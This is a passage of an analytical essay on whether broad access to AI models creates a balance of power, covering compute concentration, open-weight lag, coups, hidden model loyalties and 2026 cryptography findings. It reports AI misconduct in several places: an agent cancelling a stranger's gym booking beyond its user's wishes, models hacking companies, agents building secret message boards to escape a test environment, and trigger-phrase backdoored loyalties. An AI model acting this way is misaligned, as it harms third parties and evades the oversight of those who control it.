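Christiano ends by noting that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad. Police do this with burglars. For malicious actors, this matters more than copying, which would often be pointless anyway. If one group empties other people's bank accounts and 99 groups respond by doing the same, each may keep its 1% of the world's wealth, but there would be much less wealth in total.

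Another of Taylor's theorems describes a game in which a majority can get far more than its proportional share. A hundred players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the total equally. If 51 players secretly agree on a random number, each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of matching it, so the 51 can together expect at least 99.9% of the total.

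If 51 of 100 groups rob the other 49, they succeed because they act together and keep their plan secret. A single leak would ruin the plan, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Copying a malicious actor's strategy requires much less coordination, since each of the other 99 groups has to coordinate only within itself. A majority strong enough to stop any minority is also strong enough to rob one that did nothing wrong, so this power makes people safer only if the malicious actor isn't leading the majority.

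Outside the game, people who want to stop an attacker have to notice the plan in time, find out who is behind it, agree to act, and be able to reach the attacker or the attacker's computers. AI could help them detect a plan and trace its author, but it doesn't give them the authority to search a house or cut off the power to a data centre. A person who runs an open-weight model at home may leave few traces until the damage is done, and nobody can arrest a hostile state. If a malicious actor has 1% of the resources, the people with the other 99% are a threat only if they can complete all these steps before the actor finishes.

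### Whose aims the AIs serve

Both copying and stopping depend on people's AIs working for them. AI alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the aims people intend, and Christiano considers a failure of alignment the most important way his assumption could break down. If every very capable AI pursued the goal of filling the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who shared that goal.

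Equal access to such AIs would not produce a balance of power. AIs check one another only if they serve different people and so have a reason to resist each other. If they all share an aim that none of their users has, the hundred groups in Christiano's example are a single coalition of AIs, and the people who thought they controlled 99% of the resources control none of them. The AIs would not have to seize those resources. Christiano worries in the comments about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

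Zuckerberg accepts that alignment is a condition. In the essay that Meta published, he proposes a world in which each agent is loyal to its own user, and several laboratories offer models with different values as a further check. He objects to models that enforce their developer's values, and cites one that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. This fits his larger argument, because a billion agents with one company's values would hardly be a billion independent checks. But an agent loyal to its user would also be loyal to a malicious user. Zuckerberg wants legal and safety limits on that loyalty, but people who hold the weights could remove those limits.

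His explanation of how anyone would know that the agents are loyal is less convincing. He argues that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions come to use and examine them, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Mass use would expose many faults, but people could still trust agents that don't deserve it, especially if the agents are much more capable than the people examining them. An agent could also behave well in a billion everyday tasks but badly in the rare situation where it could gain a lot of power.

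An agent may do something its user never wanted, even in everyday tasks. Mowshowitz recounts that a man in Australia asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list and moved its user up. When he asked it to undo this, it couldn't. One commentator argued that the agent was aligned with its user, since it did what he had told it to do. Mowshowitz disagreed because the man plainly hadn't wanted this, and compared it to an AI that murders a neighbour to fetch a paperclip. Nothing stopped the agent, and the person who lost the place would have needed an AI guarding that booking at that moment.

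Models from several AI companies, including Meta, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. These incidents led critics of the essay to press the point about control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked the reporters what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something far more capable. Casey Newton complained in Platformer that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds the power, when the pressing question was whether anyone could control the systems.

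Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who asked why a balance of power would help if superintelligences "swarm together contrary to human preferences", and said that several laboratories were already seeing this. Platformer describes one case, in which AI agents at OpenAI set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment. When OpenAI deleted the boards, the agents made new ones.

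That case shows that a large number of AIs is not a safeguard in itself, since the agents helped one another where the parity view needs them to interfere. It doesn't show that a Google agent and a Meta agent would conspire against their owners, because the agents all came from one company and weren't working for rival users. Several laboratories with different values, as Zuckerberg suggested, would reduce the risk of a shared flaw that Bostrom had raised, unless they all made the same mistake.

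Zuckerberg also writes in the Meta essay that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same amount of power. With 1% of the world's computing power, it could then do as much as 100% does today, slightly more than everyone else's 99%. The majority could keep up by also letting their AIs direct their own improvement. Zuckerberg wants companies to devote enough computing power to this to stay competitive, while most of the total goes on working for people. He adds that an AI that sets its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as the overall balance favours people. But the majority would then rely on the AIs that people control least to keep up with its opponent.

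## Why the same model does not give everyone the same power

The hundred groups in Christiano's example each hold 1% of everything, including money and computing power. Broad access, by contrast, gives people only the same model. Their effective capability, meaning what they can achieve with the model, also depends on the computing power they run it on, their skill, their private data, and what they can do in the physical world or through institutions such as banks and courts.

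### Two users of one model

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) reports that, in a test by the research group Epoch AI, the model wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. Suppose a lone hacker and a criminal gang both download this model and want to break into the same company. The hacker can spend $1,000 on computing power, and the gang can spend $1 million.

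If the company is a harder target than the browser, an attempt might cost $1,000 and have a 0.5% chance of success. The hacker can afford one attempt, while the gang can afford a thousand. If the attempts are independent, the gang's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In practice, copies of one model probably fail in similar ways, so the gang's odds would be lower, though still far better than the hacker's.

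Skill adds to the difference in power as long as models make mistakes that a trained person would catch. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An experienced intruder in the gang can see which of the model's leads are worth following, while a beginner may not notice when it goes wrong. This advantage will probably shrink because better models need less guidance, which would bring beginners, including those who want to attack someone, closer to experts.

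The gang may also have private data, such as stolen staff passwords or a plan of the company's network, which nobody can get by downloading a model. Private data can also give one developer an advantage over another. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a technical area where closed laboratories could dominate open-weight models, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that publishes its weights sees little of how people use them on their own machines.

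Once inside the company's computers, the gang needs people who can collect and launder a ransom. The model can advise them, but it can't open a bank account in a false name or carry cash across a border. The defender can also have physical and institutional advantages. The company can unplug its servers, restore its backups and call the police, and a state can seize the gang's machines.

Of all these components, computing power is the easiest to count, and a few companies own most of it. Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that control over it is as powerful a tool of domination as secret weights. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's computing power for AI. Yank-Jacobs's figure, which includes Meta, is slightly lower, but both estimates leave about a third or less for everyone else. Computing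 power is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Meta planned to invest roughly $145 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test*. That is about 145,000 times the gang's budget. Zuckerberg relies on this sort of inequality when he says that defenders will get more intelligence out of the same models, but those who own data centres are not necessarily defenders.

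### Falling costs and lasting leads

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why a lead can last even while AI gets cheaper for everyone. They model performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money an actor invests in training, *f*ₕ(*i*) is the number of computing operations the hardware provides for that money, and *f*ₐ represents the algorithms that turn those operations into performance. Engineers and researchers keep improving both the hardware and the algorithms.

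Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training about 160-fold over four years. The actual drop was close to that. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

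Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest investors reach new levels first.

Suppose training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A laboratory with $1 billion can train the model now. A company with $100 million can do so in two years, and a research group with $1 million can do so in six. By then, the laboratory's $1 billion will buy as much training as $1 trillion does today. The research group will have the ability the laboratory had six years earlier, but the laboratory will still have a thousand times its budget. In general, an actor with 1/*R* of the laboratory's budget waits log *R* / log *g* years, where the amount of training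 a dollar buys is multiplied by *g* each year.

This helps a large defender against small attackers. A software company with the strongest model could find the flaws in its own programs before criminals with weaker models learn to exploit them. But if the largest investor is a malicious state, or a company whose leaders have turned malicious, it will get each dangerous capability before the people it threatens do. The paper recommends that governments oversee the largest investors, which would address the most severe risks at least for a time. That is sensible advice if the malicious actor is a company, but it doesn't help people threatened by their own government.

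Small leads can matter a lot. Some abilities appear abruptly when performance passes a threshold, so the leader may briefly be the only one to have them. In direct contests, the side with a slightly better model can also win most of the rewards. The paper's examples are high-speed trading, where a tiny speed advantage can be enough, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. If this is right about law, Zuckerberg's courtroom full of superintelligent lawyers would be fair only if the lawyers were almost equally capable.

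A large investor's lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gains a developer almost nothing, and smaller developers can catch up. Even then, a large investor can run more copies of the model or run them faster, as the gang does in its contest with the hacker.

The real gap may be wider than the simple model implies, because the model assumes each actor's budget stays constant. Leading companies have raised theirs. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. Leading companies also keep many of their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips.

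### How far open-weight models trail

Another starting assumption of the model is that people can use only AI systems they have trained themselves. But if a laboratory publishes the weights of a system that cost $1 billion, a group with $1 million need not wait six years for the same ability. The group's wait then depends on how far the best open-weight systems trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

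*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score.

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 and was 93 days behind, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1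 130 and Kimi K3 95. These few cases don't suggest that the gap is steadily closing. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026.

The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch published this in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available.

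Kimi may have narrowed the gap between open and closed models a little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three cyber ranges, practice networks for simulated attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it level with a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. That lag is within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

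The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers train on public questions, deliberately or not. If that also affects the tests behind Raschka's index, the true lag is longer than three months.

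A short lag doesn't mean that two models are close in ability. In the example with the three budgets, if costs fell tenfold every year instead of every two years, the research group would wait three years instead of six, but the laboratory's budget would still be a thousand times the group's throughout. A three-month lag may hardly matter if progress is slow, but fast progress could produce a new way to attack computers in that time. The lag can give defenders a head start if they are the ones with the closed model. It is also measured only from public releases, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

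### When an AI improves itself

A lead of a few months could become decisive if an AI can make itself more efficient. In an essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg imagines a hundredfold improvement. A system a hundred times as efficient as its rivals would need only about 1% of the world's machines to outweigh everyone else combined.

Suppose the system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *m* times as much from each unit as everyone else does. Its share of effective computing power is then *ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*). This is more than half when *s* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1), which is just under 1% for *m* = 100. With the same *m* and 2% of the world's computing power, the system has 2/(2 + 0.98), or about 67%, of effective computing power. If *m* is only 10, it needs a little over 9% of the world's computing power to outweigh the rest.

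At least one company is well past either threshold. If four companies together own more than 70%, the largest must own at least 17.5%. A hundredfold improvement would turn that share into more than 95% of effective computing power. These companies rent many of their machines to customers, so none could devote its full share to such a system without breaking contracts or taking machines back. But 2% would be a small part of what the largest owns.

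The most important assumption in this calculation is that nobody else improves. If the others copied enough of the discovery to become ten times as efficient, the system with 2% of the machines would fall from 67% of effective computing power to about 17%. So the speed of copying matters as much as the size of the discovery. If rivals always trailed the leader by three months, the leader would have to double its efficiency about every two weeks to stay a hundred times more efficient than they are. That would be extraordinarily fast, although a self-improving AI is the one case in which someone might expect it.

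Another assumption is that effective computing power amounts to power over other people. A hundred times as much computing doesn't usually make a model a hundred times better, because each further improvement takes more computing than the last. The system would also still need factories, weapons or human helpers to do many things in the physical world. On the other hand, the calculation treats everyone else as a single block. Companies and governments would be slow to pool their machines against one opponent, so the system might dominate them with less than half the total computing power.

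Zuckerberg suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and so check one another, but he doesn't want to rely on their AIs being benevolent. His main remedy is to divide computing power between self-improvement and serving people. This depends on Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies together building a very large amount of computing capacity.

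Zuckerberg's condition is that people direct the significant majority of *intelligence*, and directing a majority of the machines may not be enough to meet it. Suppose AI companies put 10% of their machines into self-improvement and use the other 90% to serve people. If the first group becomes a hundred times as efficient and the second doesn't improve, the self-improving AI will have about 92% of the companies' effective computing power. To meet the condition, the companies would have to pass each gain on to the machines that serve people almost as soon as the AI found it.

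In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had committed the significant majority of its computing power to serving people, and that other laboratories could do the same. This commitment concerns only the allocation of computing power, so it does not solve the problem of efficiency. It is also voluntary, and a malicious company would be the least likely to make it or keep it. Such commitments might still work against a malicious company if the other companies had far more computing power and improved nearly as fast, but people would then depend on a few very large companies to protect them.

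### The company that runs the models

Even if all users had equal computing power, the company that runs their AIs would still have power over them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, raised this objection in a response to Zuckerberg's essay the day it appeared. Shimabukuro reports in a survey of the reactions that Goertzel agrees with the goal of spreading AI widely, but argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. Goertzel compares running everyone's superintelligence on Meta's machines and under Meta's licences to "home ownership in a company town", because people would get access while Meta kept the power.

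Two neighbours with equally capable agents might keep each other in check in a dispute over a fence. But neither agent gives its owner any power over Meta, which could slow both agents down, change the advice they give or close the neighbours' accounts. The neighbours could hardly use the agents to fight back, because Meta would be running them. A billion more users would not change this as long as they all depended on Meta's machines. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would stop Meta from reading people's requests, but Meta could still switch the service off.

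Users have some power as customers because they can leave an agent they distrust for a rival company's. This is a real check on open mistreatment, but it works less well if the company changes its agents in ways users don't notice, or if the rival services are much worse. Courts and regulators can also restrain a company, as they restrain banks that hold people's money, but that protection comes from the law, not from users having equal AIs. Goertzel also points out that Zuckerberg's "everyone" has exceptions, since the essay supports export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

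Open weights considerably reduce the developer's control. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy, secretly alter it, or read what its owner asks it. Because anyone may have the weights, several companies can host the same model, and if one cuts off a customer, that customer can try another.

People who download an open-weight model still need hardware to run it. Meta's Muse Glimmer is small enough for a personal computer, according to Shimabukuro, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware than most people own. People who want to run the strongest open-weight model therefore have to rent machines, often from the same few companies that own most of them. Goodman cites a 2024 US Commerce Department report that called access to computing power a significant chokepoint for innovation with open-weight models.

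Developers also decide whether to publish their next model. People who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro will always have it, but if Moonshot and its competitors stopped releasing weights, that model would fall further behind the closed models every month. A malicious actor with a data centre could download the same weights and run ten thousand copies at once.

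## What one actor can still hide

A data centre big enough to run ten thousand copies of a model is hard to hide, because it needs land, a power line and a great many chips. Its owner can much more easily hide what happens inside. The hidden advantage could be a stronger, unreleased model, a private discovery such as an unknown software flaw, a secret plan, or a model secretly built to serve one party. Supporters of the parity view expect many observers with the same AI to expose such secrets. The AI helps with this only if it lets an observer find the secret independently or recognise its effects.

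### Unreleased models

People can't learn what a developer has in reserve by using its released models. A customer can measure how good Claude Fable 5.2 is, but can't measure the model Anthropic's staff are using to build its successor. Outsiders learn how good that model is from the company, a leak, or somebody the company lets in.

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite unsure of the figure and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't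 surprise them.

The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

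If the estimate is right, keeping a model private for a given time now puts a developer further ahead of the public than it used to. Three months now gives the same lead that six months would have given at the old pace.

Readers can't check most of METR's assessment of Anthropic for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have drawn different conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards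 Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that nothing observed so far would stop progress from speeding up further. That conclusion matters to anyone worried about self-improving AI, but hardly anyone outside the company can test it.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since a method for speeding up AI research would help a malicious developer as much as a responsible one. But a company, even a malicious one, could give the same reason for hiding almost anything valuable about an unreleased model.

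An earlier report by Anthropic shows how much can depend on an outside reader. In the version it published in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate at just under a twofold speed-up and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and there is no need to suspect bad faith. Still, the public learned of the company's doubts only because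 METR had read the private version.

Officials may know more than the public about unreleased AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States, examines these models more thoroughly than people realise, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). This scrutiny offers some protection against a company that turns malicious, but none against a malicious government, which would learn about each new model before the people it wanted to dominate.

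### Exclusive access and coups

The danger of leaving the strongest models to a few people is clearest in the case of a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers could do much of their work, and it could be loyal to one person.

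Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. It lists three things that would make a coup more likely: an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the capabilities a coup would need.

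Suppose the head of an AI company has a model that can plan a coup and break into the army's networks, while parliament, the courts and rival companies have last year's model. The others may not recognise the early steps of the plan, and they can't find the security flaws in the networks that the new model would exploit. If they had the new model too, they could ask it what someone in the company head's position might do, watch for signs of it, and repair the networks. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties.

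The parity view is strongest for coups, because sharing the model directly reduces the relative advantage that a coup depends on. The plotters also need people to keep obeying them long after they seize power, which gives opponents time to use their AI.

But the argument supports something narrower than broad access. Giving the new model to several hundred organisations might be enough to stop the head of one company, and could be done without giving everyone else help with weapons and break-ins. How far to share depends largely on who the plotter is likely to be. A head of state may already control the ministries and the army, and may have appointed many of the judges, so sharing the model among them would achieve little. Opposition parties, journalists, regional governments and other countries would need it as well, along with enough computing power to run it and some means of acting on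 what they learned.

### Models that secretly serve one party

A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the law while covertly advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty could spread. A CEO whose company has replaced most of its researchers with AI tells that AI to make the next model loyal to the CEO personally. That model then passes the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually an army adopts one of these models for its weapons and command systems.

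Broad access doesn't remove a secret loyalty from a model, and it may multiply the damage. A plotter who has compromised one model has an agent in all ten ministries if they all use that model because it is the best, but in only one if each ministry uses an unrelated model. Bostrom's worry that AIs built from one published design would share a flaw applies with more force here, because someone planted the flaw deliberately.

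Whether a billion users would notice a model's hidden loyalty depends on how the loyalty works. Suppose that when a model is asked to choose between two equally good suppliers, it picks its developer's own supplier 55% of the time. A tester who gives it 800 such choices has about an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual level of statistical significance. Anyone with an account could run this test in an afternoon, and with a billion users, somebody probably will.

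A loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a secret phrase is far harder to find, because the model would pass any test that didn't include the phrase. If the phrase is twenty random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. A billion people who each tried a billion different phrases would have about one chance in 20 billion of finding the right one.

Open weights give researchers a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty, because they can examine the numbers inside the model as well as its answers. But researchers can't yet reliably tell from the weights what a model will do in every situation. Training records or testimony from an employee who saw the instructions would be better evidence, but releasing the weights provides neither. A developer could also put the loyalty only in the version it sells to the army, where the public version's billion users would never encounter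 it.

### Hidden plans

Malicious actors keep their plans in their heads and private files, which an observer cannot see just by having the same AI. Plots have usually been discovered because someone involved talked or because the preparations left traces.

AI can make it less likely that someone involved in a plot will give it away. If each person has a 2% chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others, a plot of a hundred people has a 13% chance of staying secret for the year, and a plot of five has a 90% chance. A plotter who replaces the other ninety-five people with AI agents removes most of the possible informers, unless the developer designed the agents to report crimes and the plotter fails to undo this.

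Observers can use AI to look for traces of what an actor is hiding. An agent that reads shipping records, company filings and satellite photographs might connect two purchases that no human analyst would have looked at together. But people don't have equal access to records. Banks have data on their customers' payments and telephone companies have data on who called whom, while most people have little beyond their own. A state that can demand all of this data would gain far more from AI surveillance than its citizens would from using AI to watch the state.

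Open weights give users more independence from the developer than any other form of access, but they also remove one source of such records, because no company sees what people ask a model they run at home.

### How long a discovery stays secret

The parity view is more convincing for private discoveries, because anyone can look for a flaw in a widely used program. The more people look, the sooner one of them should find a flaw that a malicious actor has kept secret.

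Suppose that each searcher has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. With one searcher, the flaw stays secret for a year with probability 0.99¹², or about 89%. With *n* searchers who work independently, the probability is 0.99¹²ⁿ, which is about 50% for six searchers and 0.2% for fifty. On these numbers, if fifty people had the AI that one person had, at least one of them would almost certainly find the flaw within a year.

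This result assumes that the fifty searchers work independently. If they all run the same model with the same instructions on the same program, and it overlooks the same part every time, they find no more than one searcher would, and the flaw still has an 89% chance of surviving the year. Real searchers fall somewhere in between. If the fifty divide into five independent groups whose members search identically, the chance is 55%. Broad access to a single model gives the world more searchers but may also make them more alike. Several models from different developers would expose more flaws than the same number of copies of one model.

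A flaw may also be too hard for the widely available model to find. Suppose that each searcher using this model has a 2% chance per month of finding any given flaw in half of an attacker's secret flaws, and no chance of finding the rest. The average chance across all the flaws is still 1% in the first month. Within a year, fifty independent searchers will almost certainly find all of the easier half and none of the harder half. An attacker with a stronger unreleased model would have many secret flaws of the harder kind, so keeping the model hidden can also help keep those flaws hidden.

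An attacker may need a flaw to stay hidden for only a week, not a whole year. Against fifty independent searchers, it has about an 89% chance of lasting a week and a 61% chance of lasting a month. Someone who finds the flaw may also keep it secret. If only one finder in five would report it, the chance that nobody has reported it after a year rises from 0.2% to 30%. By then several attackers may have it. The original attacker would have no advantage over the others, but the program's users would be worse off.

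Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined about 200 exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that an exploit and the flaw behind it last 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in web browsers and phone software. It estimated that someone else found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

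In the illustration, a single searcher finds 11% of flaws in a year. All the outsiders in the world together did about as well as half of one such searcher by RAND's figure, and about as well as one or two by Harvard's. The two studies probably differ because a group that hoards exploits prefers flaws that others will not easily find. Either way, a secret flaw was fairly safe in 2017, even though thousands of skilled people were looking.

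Those rates come from human searchers, and AI may have made them obsolete. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, including many that people had missed. A better model increases both the number of searchers and each searcher's chance of finding a flaw. If one searcher has a 1% chance of finding a flaw each month, the flaw has an 89% chance of lasting the year. If the monthly chance is 10%, that falls to 28%. Learning whether two AI searches tend to find the same flaws requires comparing their lists, but in the most important case of 2026 the lists are secret.

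### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. Unlike a flaw in one program, a weakness in the mathematics can affect every program that relies on it. If only one actor knew of such a weakness, that actor could read other people's secrets for years, and those people would have no way to tell.

At first the laboratories published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published four more papers, on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of new methods meant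 to withstand future quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). The attack in those papers would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

The companies had also made discoveries that they did not publish. VandeHei reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public learned of this on 2 December, when three US bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems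 that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

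Outsiders have had to guess at the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most of today's web traffic, are affected. Based on which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. But the Financial Times' sources said that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the standard version of RSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

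Two companies found weaknesses separately. This would be good evidence that secrets of this kind don't last if they had found the same ones, but the statement doesn't say whether they did. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain hidden. Suppose each company found ten weaknesses, and five were on both lists. Then each company found half of what the other found, which suggests that there are about twenty in all and that only five remain undiscovered. If just one weakness was on both lists, the estimate is a hundred in all, with eighty-one still undiscovered. If the companies' models search in similar ways, the true totals are higher than these estimates. Only officials who have both lists can do this calculation.

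As far as is publicly known, people with unreleased models found these weaknesses, so broad access did not expose them. The two companies are now adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which reduces the number of searchers. In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of independent searchers from fifty to three would raise a secret's chance of lasting the year from 0.2% to 70%. That extra time is useful if everyone who knows the secret is spending it on repairs, but harmful if one of them is using the secret.

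The government may want to reduce the number further. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for the work and give it a first look at significant findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed that it had asked for a pause. Sam Altman said the government should decide who sees such findings and when.

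*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, and that people need time to prepare. But she separates caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts mean less reason for trust. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

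She is probably right about containment. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A developer 90 days behind the models of October would match them in January. It would still have to search, and might look in the wrong places. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027, and many organisations with fewer engineers will surely take longer.

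However, her argument doesn't show that everyone should have the strongest models. It is also consistent with giving them only to a few hundred cryptographers who agree to report what they find. Soghoian, an independent security expert, wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. As he understands it, those who know about the findings are now sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

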